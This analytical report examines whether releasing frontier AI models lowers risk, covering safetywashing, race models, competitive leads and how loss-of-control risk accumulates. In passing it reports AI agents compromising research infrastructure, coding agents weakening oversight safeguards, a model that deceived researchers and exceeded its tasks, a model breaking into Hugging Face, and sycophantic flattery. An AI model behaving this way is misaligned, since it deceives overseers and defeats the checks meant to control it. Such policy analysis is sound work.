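*s* may be lower than *c*, because agents do best on tasks with a clear score, such as making code run faster. Anthropic's supervision project also had a clear score, because its researchers knew the right answers, but nobody has a comparable score for whether a model is hiding its aims. However, agents are well suited to much practical safety work, such as watching training runs and fixing security flaws.

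Not everyone who can see the internal figures is reassured by them. Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called in September for companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules.

### Whether safety improves along with capability

A company might answer that it doesn't need to speed up safety research separately because more capable models are safer anyway. Ren, Basart, Khoja and colleagues (2024) examined the evidence for this in *Safetywashing*. They gave each of dozens of models a single capability score, based on ordinary tests of knowledge and reasoning, and compared it with the model's scores on safety tests.

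Many of the safety scores rose closely with capability, including those on TruthfulQA, which checks whether a model repeats common misconceptions. A model that knows more will tend to do better on it, even if no one has worked on making it more honest. Other scores barely changed with capability, and scores on tests of hazardous knowledge got worse as capability rose. The researchers warned that developers could present ordinary capability gains as safety progress, which they called "safetywashing".

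*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal, Mazeika and colleagues, 2025) later tested honesty more directly by asking models neutral questions to find out what they believed, then pressuring them to say something else. Larger models knew more of the right answers but were no more honest. The models in both studies are old by 2026 standards, so the scores may no longer hold, but it still matters for a net-risk claim whether a safety score rises automatically with capability. If it does, the gain may be real, but it isn't evidence that a release sped up safety research. If it doesn't, researchers still have to find ways to improve it, and they have less time to do so as models become more capable.

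### Learning from failures in use

Testers can't think of everything people will do with a model. The case for gradual release is that developers should find their mistakes while models are too weak for those mistakes to be disastrous, and fix them before giving a stronger model to more people.

Wide use is especially good at revealing rare failures. If a model fails once in every 100,000 conversations, a company that tests 10,000 has about a 10% chance of seeing the failure. In a million conversations, the failure will almost certainly happen at least once, though someone still has to notice it.

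A company may not need the public to generate that many conversations. Anthropic's contractors alone generated around 133 million exchanges in eleven months. The public adds variety, because contractors work on assigned tasks, while the public includes lonely people, bored teenagers and people in crisis.

OpenAI found a failure of this kind in April 2025, after it updated GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT. Users noticed that the new version flattered them and endorsed bad ideas, and OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the company's offline tests and a small trial with users had looked good. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery in its release process. Wide use exposed the problem, though the company might have caught it earlier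 by listening to those testers.

Microsoft learned something similar in February 2023 from a more limited release. It had opened its Bing chatbot to people from a waiting list, and some of them held much longer conversations than the company expected. The chatbot could become erratic and hostile after fifteen or more questions, so Microsoft capped conversation length.

Companies found some of the more worrying failures of 2026 internally. In July, OpenAI discovered that AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure, and it paused one type of training on its latest models for two weeks while it strengthened its defences. In October, it reported that two internal coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behaviour, according to EconoTimes. A company can learn a lot from such incidents without giving the public access to the model. Internal use still carries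 risk, because an agent with access to research systems can do damage that a public chatbot can't.

The main objection to learning by release is that some failures cannot be undone. OpenAI could withdraw a flattering chatbot in a few days, but nobody can withdraw a virus or recover every copy of stolen weights. A scheming model would add to the problem by hiding its aims and behaving well at every stage when people could still stop it. Its developers would become more confident after each uneventful stage and give it more access.

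Gradual release is therefore a good way to learn about frequent, visible faults that a company can undo. The company needs other evidence about faults that could kill many people the first time they occur, and it needs that evidence before it widens access.

### Whether safety work only postpones failure

Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, in *AI Safety*, argue that safety measures can make matters worse. They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. When she is four feet up, she asks for chalk, which will help her climb higher but won't stop her from falling. Someone who gives her the chalk turns a few broken bones into a fatal accident. The argument about AI has the same structure:

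1. An AI safety failure will occur. (The philosophers suggest counting any event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.)
2. The more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse things will be.
3. Safety measures make AI more powerful by the time it first fails.
4. If doing something would make things worse, one shouldn't do it.

The conclusion is that developers shouldn't take safety measures. The philosophers offer this as a puzzle and ask anyone who finds it absurd to say which premise is false. They exempt ordinary precautions such as door locks, because locks don't lead to more powerful burglars.

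Cappelen and colleagues doubt that good enough safety work would prevent the failure altogether, because every safeguard depends at some point on fallible people or devices. They add that destruction takes almost no control compared with the very fine control needed for near-perfect safety. Even if safety kept up on average, it would sometimes fall behind, and one lapse with a powerful enough system could be disastrous.

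These reasons to doubt that safety work will succeed fall well short of showing that it is certain to fail, but the argument doesn't need certainty. Suppose that a failure now would kill 10,000 people, and that safety work would either prevent failure for good or postpone it until it killed a million. Safety work would then need more than a 99% chance of success to reduce expected deaths. If the postponed failure would kill 15,000, it would need only more than a one-in-three chance. The chance of success required depends on how quickly the damage grows with the power of the system.

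A better reply is that the first failure may not be the last. If an early disaster kills 10,000 people and development continues, the larger disaster may follow anyway, and refusing to take safety measures will have saved nobody. Cappelen and colleagues consider a terrorist who plans to destroy a village, then a town, then a city. Saving the village makes the first successful attack larger, but saving it is clearly right if the other attacks will happen regardless. They respond that the loss of the village might prompt the town to protect itself. That is possible, but it is hard to reconcile with their reply to people who hope to learn from AI failures, that human institutions may be too slow to apply the lessons.

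One can also reduce the damage from a failure. Handles fixed to the cliff would help the climber go higher but would also let her slow her fall. Cappelen and colleagues accept that providing them could be a great idea. Limits on what an AI agent can access may work the same way.

The argument identifies a way that learning from release could backfire, though it doesn't show that safety work is a mistake. Suppose a company uses what it learns from the public to fix the faults people notice. Its models look safer, so investors provide more money and customers trust the models with more important work. If the fixes haven't solved the underlying problem, the next failure happens in a stronger system, where it can do more damage. A claimant should therefore show that fixes learned from one model also prevent failures that later models weren't specifically trained to avoid.

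### The evidence a claimant could supply

A company that claims a release sped up safety research should be able to name the projects that benefited. For each one, it should explain what the researchers could not have done with an older model, with only internal use of the new model, or with access limited to selected groups. It should also show that other developers have adopted the results, since a model that writes well can produce many papers that have no effect on practice.

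Anthropic's supervision project meets only part of this standard. It is a specific project with a measured result, but it didn't depend on a release.

A company could also test the claim before a general release. Suppose 60 outside safety groups ask for access. The company gives the model to 30 of them, chosen at random, and the other 30 continue with the best models available. After six months, reviewers who don't know which groups had the new model judge what each group has achieved. If the groups with access did no better, the company would have little reason to expect a large gain in safety research from general release. If they did much better, it would have good evidence for extending access to the other 30, but would still need to show why everyone else should have the model.

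## Testing the claim that release preserves a valuable lead

A release that helps neither defenders nor safety researchers could still lower risk by paying for a careful company's place at the front of the field. This argument has four premises:

1. The developer is more careful than its rivals.
2. Releasing the model keeps the developer ahead, by bringing in revenue, data, talented staff or influence.
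3. The developer will spend its lead on safety.
4. Spending the lead lowers the total risk.

Some developers make the same argument about countries, but one company can't use a country's lead by itself. Suppose the United States is a year ahead of China, and the leading American company is a month ahead of the next one. If the leading company pauses, an American rival passes it after about a month. The United States could use the whole year only if all its companies slowed down together.

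### How large the leads are

Estimates of the gaps vary widely, partly because they measure different things.

| Gap | Estimate | Date | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos Preview over OpenAI's best model | About 3 weeks | April 2026 | Time until AISI reported similar scores on its hacking tests |
| Anthropic's internal Model 2 over Mythos 5 | About 1 month | August 2026 | A general capability index |
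| Closed frontier models over open-weight models | 6 to 10 months, and less since | 2025 | AISI's internal hacking evaluations |
| US models over Chinese models | 12 to 24 months | Undated | A scenario paper from Anthropic |

The three-week figure is the gap between the dates when outsiders learned of the two models. Anthropic had been using an early version of Mythos Preview for six weeks before it announced the model, and OpenAI presumably had GPT-5.5 for some time before AISI reported on it. The gap between the dates when the two laboratories first had these models could have been longer or shorter.

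How large an advance Model 2 appears to be depends on the test. Mowshowitz reads its 1.5-point advantage on the index as about a month of progress, but suspects this estimate is too low because Anthropic built the model for internal work. Model 2 scored much higher than Mythos 5 on CoBench, the test built from problems that Anthropic's staff have already solved, which suggests a larger advance.

The figure for China is the least reliable. CalcSnippets' *Anthropic's 2028 Scenario Paper Is a Reminder* reports that Anthropic puts US models 12 to 24 months ahead. But Anthropic's paper describes two possible futures, so the number may apply to one of them rather than to the present. The security commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* treats the freely available Chinese model GLM 5.3 as equal to Mythos 5 but offers no test. Anyone who relies on a national lead has to say which estimate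 is closer to the truth, because the size of the lead determines how much room there is for a pause.

### A simple model of a race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race among *n* teams to create the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability *c* between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* finishes first. Its AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

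A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it thinks another team's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose everyone knows everyone's capability, and the leader is ahead of the second team by *Δ*. To overtake the leader, the second team must cut its safety level to below *s* − *Δ*, so its payoff from winning is at most *s* − *Δ*. If it lets the leader win, its payoff is *s*(1 − *e*). It has no reason to overtake as long as *s*(1 − *e*) is at least *s* − *Δ*, which gives the highest safety level that the leader can afford:

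s = Δ/e (or 1, if Δ is larger than e)

A bigger lead therefore makes the winner safer, as the lead argument needs. But the formula also implies that a company can make a race more dangerous by joining it, even if it means to make the race safer. With *e* = 1 and a lead of 0.6, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.6, and the chance of disaster is 40%. If a well-meaning newcomer arrives 0.1 behind the leader, the leader cuts its safety level to 0.1, and the chance of disaster rises to 90%. If the newcomer instead takes the lead by 0.1, it chooses a safety level of 0.1, and the chance of disaster is again 90%. In this model, a team's care depends on its position in the race and not on its character, so the model does not include the first premise of the lead argument. A company that claims it would stay careful with a rival close behind needs to show that it differs from the teams in the model.

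The chance of disaster also depends on the number of teams and what they know. The table shows this chance, calculated from the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues with *e* = 1 and *μ* = 2.

| What teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even their own | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

More competitors usually increase the danger. So does more information, because a team that knows it is weak has a reason to take risks, and a leader that sees a rival close behind has a reason to cut corners. With five fully informed teams, halving the enmity between them lowers the risk from 67% to 45%.

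As an exception to the general rule, extra teams make the race safer if teams know only their own capability and skill matters far more than corner-cutting. With *e* = 0.5 and *μ* = 6, two teams have a 2.1% chance of disaster and five have 0.5%. Only weak teams take risks in this case, and the best of five teams is less likely to be weak than the best of two.

### Later models that change the conclusion

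Each team in the 2013 model makes one choice. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms can change speed at any time while safety research advances steadily. A disaster, which would end both firms' profits, becomes possible once the more capable firm gets ahead of safety research. In most versions of the model, disaster becomes more likely as that gap widens.

In the model, a race is the only stable outcome if the danger is low. If the danger is high, firms pace themselves because racing would endanger their own profits. At intermediate levels, either outcome can be stable, depending on what each firm expects the other to do. The firms care only about their profits, so they may keep racing at a level of danger the public would find intolerable.

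Information has the opposite effect from the one in the earlier model. When firms can hide new capabilities for a time, one can build a larger lead before its rival responds, so breaking a tacit truce becomes more tempting. Secrecy may be safer if companies commit once and for all, while openness may be safer if they can observe and respond to each other. The second case seems closer to reality, since frontier companies release new models every few months and react to each other's releases.

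Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, examines how much competition speeds up AI companies. His scenario begins with AI that automates machine-learning engineering and ends with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Three racing companies get through this period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. A shared rule limiting the computing power each company puts into capability research would lengthen the period to 69 months and reduce the chance to 4.1%. Gan takes the 18 months and the 75% from another group's judgements as a worked example, so the large difference between the two cases is more informative than either probability.

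Slowing down helps in this model because safety knowledge builds up every month. If researchers learned little in the extra time, and most of the danger came from having a powerful model in use, a slower company could face more risk because it would spend longer at each dangerous level.

Gan finds that if one company slows down alone, its rivals partly slow down too, so the risk falls, though by much less than under a common rule. Anthropic expects a worse outcome in its policy, with the least careful developers setting the pace. But Gan holds safety effort fixed, so his model can't show what would be lost if an unusually careful company fell behind. He also finds that if every company published its capability findings immediately, all of them would slow to the coordinated pace, because nobody could get ahead. In his model, companies race mostly because they hope to gain a lead. But real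 companies publish late and selectively, and foreign rivals read what they publish.

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants who were behind were more inclined to choose the unsafe option, and they responded to what their opponents had done. A game is weak evidence of how a company's board behaves. Still, Mowshowitz thinks that falling behind Anthropic is having a large effect on OpenAI. If he is right, one drawback of a careful company's lead is that it makes a rival less careful.

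### What release does to a lead

Revenue pays for computing power and staff, but a company with products on sale already has revenue. A new release should get credit only for the revenue it adds beyond what the older models bring in.

Influence is harder to measure. In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic argued that safety practices spread only if someone makes them practical enough for a competitive company to use, and that this work is best done inside a frontier company. It also thinks policymakers take it more seriously because it builds widely used models. Other developers have adopted one of its examples, Constitutional AI, which trains models against written principles. That is good evidence of influence, but Anthropic published the method in December 2022, before it had released a model to the public.

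The same Risk Report lists three ways in which Anthropic may be speeding up its competitors:

- They can distil its models, which means training their own models on Claude's outputs.
- They can learn its methods from leaks or by studying its products.
- Its commercial success attracts investment to the whole industry, and its orders for computing power encourage suppliers to build more.

Even if Anthropic's own safeguards work, competitors may therefore reach similar capabilities sooner and with weaker safeguards.

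Distillation is the effect most closely tied to release, because it requires access to the model. Digital Applied reports that in February, Anthropic accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic launched a new model during MiniMax's campaign, and MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours, according to The National CIO Review's *Claude AI Model Extraction*. If Anthropic's account is accurate, MiniMax thought the newest release was well worth copying. The figures don't show how many months of work copying saved MiniMax.

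Copying also creates a safety risk, because distilled models are unlikely to keep the safeguards that block help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, according to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*. Anthropic now shows users of its newest public model, Fable 5, summaries in place of the model's full reasoning and some of the text it writes between steps of a task. To test these defences, the company trained other models on the resulting transcripts. The defences clearly reduced what those models gained in coding and hacking, but the results for biology were mixed, and Anthropic calls the defences "not yet highly robust" against people who try to get around them.

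Suppose that without releasing its current model, a company would build a dangerous AI system in 24 months and its nearest rival would build one in 30. Revenue from the release would speed the company up by two months, but imitating the released model would speed the rival up by three.

| Choice | Company finishes after | Rival finishes after | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| No release | 24 months | 30 months | 6 months |
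| Release, with 3 months lost to imitation | 22 months | 27 months | 5 months |
| Release, with 1 month lost to imitation | 22 months | 29 months | 7 months |

In the second row, the release shortens the lead it was supposed to protect. In the third, it lengthens the lead but still leaves people less time to prepare. If the company uses its whole lead for safety work and puts its system into use only when the rival finishes, the system goes into use after 29 months instead of 30, but researchers get seven months with the finished system instead of six. The trade is worthwhile only if they learn more from the extra month with the finished system than they lose by having one month less overall.

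### Whether acceleration could lower risk

Anthropic doesn't think it's obvious that speeding up AI development makes AI more dangerous. It accepts that speed leaves less time to study models that are capable enough to be informative but not yet dangerous, less time to practise with safeguards, and less time for society to adapt and pass laws. But it also gives three ways in which speed might help.

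First, speed could preserve democracies' lead over authoritarian states. This works only if democracies speed up more than their rivals, and distillation by Chinese companies tends to narrow the lead.

Faster AI development could also make it more likely that people build very advanced AI with training methods similar to today's, which Anthropic thinks are less prone to produce dangerous goals than some alternatives. This argument depends on a guess about which methods would come next. Given more time, some safety research might produce better methods.

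Anthropic's last reason is that if advanced AI arrives while chips are still fairly scarce, its developers can't run as many copies or improve it as quickly. But Anthropic also lists encouraging suppliers to provide more computing power as an accelerating effect. The argument is weaker if a company speeds up chip production along with AI progress.

Anthropic leans towards caution elsewhere. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* quotes the company as writing in June that it thought slowing AI development effectively "would likely be a good thing". But Anthropic doubts that one company can slow the others.

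### When the lead belongs to a country

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026) argues for a national lead because he fears that autocratic states would use powerful AI for repression. Semafor's *Anthropic CEO Amodei warns of AI’s fast-coming changes* summarises the essay as arguing that democracies have to move fast enough to outpace autocracies, yet carefully enough to avoid catastrophe.

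If he is right, a national lead could prevent a lasting tyranny, which some people would count as a catastrophe in itself. But that doesn't mean any particular American company has to release a model. If Anthropic held one back and OpenAI took first place, the American lead would be about as long as before.

Strong fear of a rival's success also makes a race more dangerous. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, someone who thinks a rival country's success is nearly as bad as a disaster has an *e* close to 1. A lead of 0.3 then allows a safety level of only about 0.3. For companies with an *e* of 0.5, the same lead would allow a level of 0.6.

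According to *Against racing to AGI* (2025), supporters of a national race think each country does better by racing whatever the other does, even though both would be better off if neither raced. The paper replies that racing makes the other country more likely to race, so a government can't treat its rival's speed as fixed. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that a race would promote secrecy and make it much harder for the United States and China to work together on safety research. These objections are weaker if China would race at full speed regardless, but that depends on Chinese policy, so a company can't settle it by testing its own model.

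A country can also lose its lead to theft. Anthropic accepts that its security doesn't cover state attackers who use chains of previously unknown software flaws, and believes the same is true of every other frontier developer. If a foreign state copied the weights of the best American model, it could close much of the gap in a day. This danger remains even if the company doesn't release the model, because the weights are still on its servers.

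### Promises to spend a lead

A lead lowers risk only if the company eventually gives some of it up. Anthropic's commitment to delay when it is clearly ahead is the most explicit promise to do this, but it applies only under narrow conditions.

Version 3.1 of Anthropic's policy limits the promise to "highly capable" models. A model qualifies if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI's contribution to research has plausibly doubled the pace of progress. The promise also depends on clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, and it lapses once Anthropic no longer believes its lead is significant.

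The policy does not define "soon" or "significant" numerically, and Anthropic judges both for itself. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether the promise applies. A company in this position has little reason to look hard for proof that it is far ahead.

If OpenAI is only weeks behind, as it seemed to be in April, the promise doesn't apply, however capable the model is. But suppose Anthropic is six months ahead and stops. Its lead shrinks by a month every month, and faster if rivals are copying its released models. If Anthropic considers a two-month lead too short to be significant, it has at most four months for safety work. If the work needs six months, the promise lets Anthropic resume with a third of it undone.

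Fudenberg and Koh describe a similar strategy in which the leader stops and waits until either safety research or its rival catches up. In their model, though, two firms that are level and only slightly ahead of safety research both pause. Anthropic's commitments require a delay between equals only if every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety argument and Anthropic can't yet match them. (The policy adds that the company would strongly consider pausing in other cases.)

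Amodei himself has described the pressure against using a lead for safety work. In a passage Lockwood quotes, he predicts that the race will make it "increasingly hard to focus on addressing autonomy risks" and calls legislation the only solution. According to Fudenberg and Koh, he called in September for slowing frontier AI development so that safety research and institutions could catch up, and Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk soon voiced support.

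Six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and the chip maker Nvidia, agreed on 29 September to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which provides for safety controls and audits but sets no penalties and no limit on the speed of AI development. Gan expects it not to slow the race, because each company still gains as much as before from going faster.

### Models that companies held back in 2026

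Companies did restrict, delay or cancel several releases during the year, at some commercial cost.

| Model | Decision | Reason the company gave |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos Preview | April: access only for vetted defenders | Its skill at finding and exploiting software flaws |
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | By June: invitation only, with a more heavily filtered public version called Fable 5 | Its powerful capabilities |
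| OpenAI's Astra | August: slower work towards release | Critical hacking ability that OpenAI couldn't rule out |
| Anthropic's Model 2 | August: no plans for release, but heavy internal use | An exploratory version that it never meant to release |
| OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra | September: cancelled | It fell short of the company's safety bar |

Anthropic's treatment of Mythos 5 shows that a company can restrict a model's most dangerous uses and still keep much of the revenue from releasing it. Anthropic's system card (2026) describes Mythos 5 and Fable 5 as two configurations of one model with the same weights. Fable 5 blocks a wider range of requests. So the alternative to a fully open release is sometimes a restricted release that still earns revenue.

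OpenAI's cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra is the clearest case of a company giving up a product because of how it behaved. OpenAI had planned to launch the model in October and expected it to be much better at working without human help. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026), which draws on The Wall Street Journal, reports that in internal tests the model disregarded instructions, tried to deceive researchers and went beyond its assigned tasks. OpenAI confirmed that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

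Mowshowitz, often a critic of both OpenAI and Anthropic, thinks that both have made mostly good decisions about what to release and when. This is a problem for any argument that assumes OpenAI is careless. Anthropic may still be more careful, but if the difference is small, having Anthropic in front brings only a small benefit, while the harm from the race stays the same.

Anthropic's decision to keep Model 2 in-house is a problem for the second premise. Anthropic says it trains many exploratory versions as part of its normal research, so the decision wasn't a safety delay. Axios reports that the company isn't slowing development broadly, and quotes an analyst who thinks Anthropic could reach human-level AI first if its competitors hold back and it doesn't. A company that keeps its best model in-house can still use it for research and gives competitors nothing to distil. Withholding a model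 may therefore protect a lead better than releasing it, as long as older products bring in enough revenue. It also hides capabilities from rivals, which on Fudenberg and Koh's account makes mutual restraint harder, although Anthropic reduced that problem by disclosing that Model 2 exists and publishing some of its scores.

The company did not stop developing stronger models in any of these cases. OpenAI moved most of the computing power it took from Astra to other models, launched GPT-6 Astra in September, and had GPT-6.2 Astra ready for AISI's tests by the start of December. The closest example of using a lead to slow down was OpenAI's two-week pause in one type of training in July, which followed a security failure. A company that wants credit for planning to use its lead this way later should say which work it would stop, for how long, what safety research it would do in that time, and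 how outsiders could tell that it had stopped.

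## Testing the claim that rival models already pose the same risk

A company that can't show a useful lead may instead argue that releasing its model will make little difference because its rivals already offer models that are just as dangerous.

This argument alone can show only that the release adds very little risk, so the company needs a separate benefit to claim that risk falls. Suppose a release would add 0.40 percentage points of risk if no rival had a comparable model, but adds only 0.05 points because several do. If the model also helps defenders enough to remove 0.08 points, the total falls by 0.03 points. But defenders can use the rival models too, so that benefit would be hard to show.

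Drawing users away from a badly guarded rival fits the argument better, but it mostly prevents accidents, because attackers have no reason to switch.

### What companies' frameworks allow

Among the six companies that Williams and colleagues found comparing their models' risks with rivals', OpenAI sets out the most explicit conditions. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels of dangerous capability: High, which significantly increases an existing danger, and Critical, which could create a new kind of danger. If another developer develops or releases a model at either level without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own safeguards for that kind of capability. It must first "rigorously confirm" that this has happened, and it may make the change only if it:

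1. judges that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
2. publicly acknowledges the change;
3. keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's; and
4. shares information to back up that claim.

A rival's unreleased model can count as a basis for an adjustment, but attackers can't use a model that stays on the rival's servers unless someone steals it. The first condition therefore has to rule out adjustments based on models that attackers can't reach.

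These conditions may change. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced that the company would revise the framework, after one of its models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and Astra showed signs of Critical hacking ability. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* shows that the company was still classifying Astra under the existing framework on 1 September.

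Anthropic's 2023 policy let it loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe, and only in consultation with governments. From October 2024, Anthropic could lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protection. The 2026 rewrite dropped the fixed list of safeguards for future models, so Anthropic no longer needed an exception.

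In the current version, in force since July, Anthropic can use rivals' models to help justify going ahead at all. If it judges that the industry's overall risk is high and relies partly on this comparison, its Risk Report must cover four more subjects:

- how its models and safeguards compare with competitors';
- how the comparison affected its assessment;
- what benefits, if any, come from continuing; and
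- what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

The comparison can also raise Anthropic's standards. If a competitor introduces a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic promises to make a serious effort to match it, but doesn't commit to delaying a model until it does. It also plans to keep its protections against known chemical and biological weapons at least as strong as they are now, whatever its competitors do.

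The other four companies gave rivals' models a smaller or vaguer role in the versions that Williams and colleagues examined.

| Company | Version | How other models affect the assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | September 2025 | It may adjust the security of a model's weights if public models with similar abilities have weaker security |
| Meta | February 2025 | A model is critical only if a threat scenario would not occur without that particular model |
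| Microsoft | February 2025 | It measures the ability a model adds to available tools, including open-weight models |
| Amazon | February 2025 | It measures the ability a model adds to public research and existing tools, which might include other models |

Google DeepMind had gone further in February 2025, writing that its adoption of its own protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. It removed that line that September. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) reported in July that Google DeepMind and Meta were among the companies publishing fuller frameworks, so the table's wording for those two may be out of date.

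If two companies have equally dangerous models, a literal reading of Meta's test has the odd result that neither is critical, because an attacker who lost access to one could use the other. Williams and colleagues note it is unclear how Meta applies the test in practice.

### Comparing a rival's model and safeguards

Williams and colleagues break the argument into three steps. The company has to show that the rival's model has reached the same dangerous capability, that the rival's safeguards are weaker, and that lowering its own safeguards wouldn't meaningfully raise the total risk. A company that releases a new model because a rival has a similar one needs much the same evidence.

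Developers have trouble measuring even their own models. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections because it couldn't yet tell whether the model had crossed the relevant threshold. By 7 August 2026, OpenAI thought Astra might have Critical hacking ability, but even with full access to the model, it took until 1 September to conclude that it did. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI had underestimated what the model that broke into Hugging Face could do, and so had not been monitoring it.

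A company knows much less about a rival's model than about its own. The rival's published scores may come from different tests, and the rival may exaggerate in its press releases. The company can test the public version of the rival's model itself, but the safeguards on that version may hide some of what the model can do. Joint testing would help, and companies have occasionally done it.

The rival's safeguards are also hard to judge from outside. Suppose a tester asks a rival's model 200 dangerous questions and gets 10 useful answers, an apparent failure rate of 5%. The rival may also review suspicious accounts, suspend them and report the worst to the police, and the tester might see none of this. A real attacker could lose access before getting a second useful answer. Tests can also make safeguards look stronger than they are. An outsider who tested Claude's public filters in 2025 could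 not have known that they were off for Anthropic's contractors.

A company that wants to release its model has an incentive to overestimate a rival's capability and underestimate the rival's safeguards, since both mistakes make its own model look safer.

### Whether attackers would have used the rival's model

Even if the rival's model is equally capable and has weaker safeguards, the total risk of misuse stays the same only if other conditions also hold. Williams and colleagues list three: attackers know about the rival's model, they can easily switch to it, and they gain nothing from using both models together. They rate the first two as questionable and the third as unlikely.

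Suppose 100 groups want to build a biological weapon, and a rival offers a model that is as capable as the company's but has no safeguards. If 60 of the groups know that the rival's model could help them, and 80% of those can get it running, then 48 groups already have help. The company's safeguards still hinder the other 52. If the company drops its safeguards because "the capability is already out there", it could more than double the number of groups with help.

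Evidence from real attackers is mixed. The attacks that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre described in November show that some attackers know about open models and can use them. But attackers were also paying for illegally resold access to commercial models, which suggests that free open models weren't a full substitute. The scientists whom Anthropic blocked over possible weapons work had been using Claude even though models with weaker safeguards were available. They may not have known about those models, or may have found Claude more useful.

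The condition about combining models can fail even when the two models are equally dangerous separately. Suppose an attack has two stages. The rival's model gives an attacker a 50% chance of completing the first stage and a 10% chance of completing the second, while the company's model gives 10% and 50%. An attacker with only one of the models succeeds 5% of the time. An attacker with both can use the better one at each stage and succeeds 25% of the time, so the second release makes success five times as likely. To rule this out, the company would have to test the models together, and few published safety tests do that.

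Accidents are different because their number depends on how many people use a badly guarded model. If a rival's chatbot gives dangerous medical advice, a company that copies its weak safeguards exposes its own users to the same harm. Total harm stays the same only if all of those users would otherwise have used the rival's chatbot.

### Why loss-of-control risks add up

An attacker may need only one model, but any model can escape human control by itself. Suppose that each model has an independent chance *p* of causing a loss of control. With *n* models, the chance that at least one does so is:

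risk = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If *p* is 1%, the combined risk is 1.99% for two models and 4.90% for five. The second developer's model nearly doubles the total risk even though it is no more dangerous than the first.

Lowering safeguards to match a rival's can therefore be a serious mistake. Suppose a careful company's model has a 0.2% chance of causing a loss of control and its rival's has a 1% chance, for a total risk of about 1.2%. If the careful company relaxes its safeguards to the rival's level, the total rises to 1.99%, an increase of about two-thirds.

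The combined risk is lower if the models' failures are correlated. Developers use similar training methods, and some train on the outputs of others' models, so one hidden flaw could affect many models at once. Suppose each of five models has a 1% risk. If the same flaw causes every failure, the five together also have a 1% risk. If half of each model's risk comes from a shared flaw and half from independent ones, the combined risk is about 3%. Correlation therefore supports the claim that another model adds little risk, but the company needs evidence that the models would fail for the same reason. Complete correlation is unlikely because their safeguards and uses differ.

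Correlated failures could also do more damage. If one of five models escapes, people may be able to use the other four to detect or contain it, but if all five fail together, no trustworthy model is left to help. Williams and colleagues add that escaped models might exchange code and strategies, which would make them harder to control than any one alone. A company that considers only the chance of at least one failure will miss this added damage.

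### How small increases accumulate

OpenAI will adjust its safeguards only if the overall risk doesn't "meaningfully" increase, and Anthropic's older exception relied on its own addition to the risk being "small". Neither company gave a number. If a company treats a 5% increase in the existing risk as small, ten such increases compound to raise the risk by 63% (1.05^10 ≈ 1.63). A risk of 2% would become about 3.3%. If six companies each raised the risk by 5% once a year, it would double during the third year.

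Williams and colleagues compare this to a frog that doesn't notice the water slowly heating up. A limit tied to a fixed starting point would prevent this gradual rise. If the companies agreed never to let risk rise more than 10% above its starting level, the second increase would already break the limit. But they would need a shared estimate of the total risk and someone to track it.

Measuring each company's contribution separately can miss a large risk. Suppose five companies offer models that help attackers in the same way, and together these models raise the chance of a catastrophic attack from 1% to 3%. If any one company withdrew its model, attackers would use another and the risk would stay at 3%. Each company can therefore truthfully report a marginal risk of zero, even though the five together have added two percentage points.

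Courts have faced a similar problem with asbestos. Williams and colleagues describe a man who worked in five mines, where exposure at any two was enough to cause a fatal cancer. Precautions at a single mine wouldn't have saved him, but some courts would still hold every mine liable. So an accurate calculation of marginal risk may not excuse a company, legally or morally.

The argument can also let the least careful developer set everyone's standard. Suppose five companies each have one model, and attackers make 1,000 serious attempts on each. If the models' safeguards block 99%, 99%, 97%, 95% and 80% of attempts, a total of 300 get through. If the four companies with stronger safeguards relax them to match the weakest, 1,000 get through. OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than the other developer would barely help, because a company could keep it by blocking 81%. If all four did that,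 960 attempts would get through.

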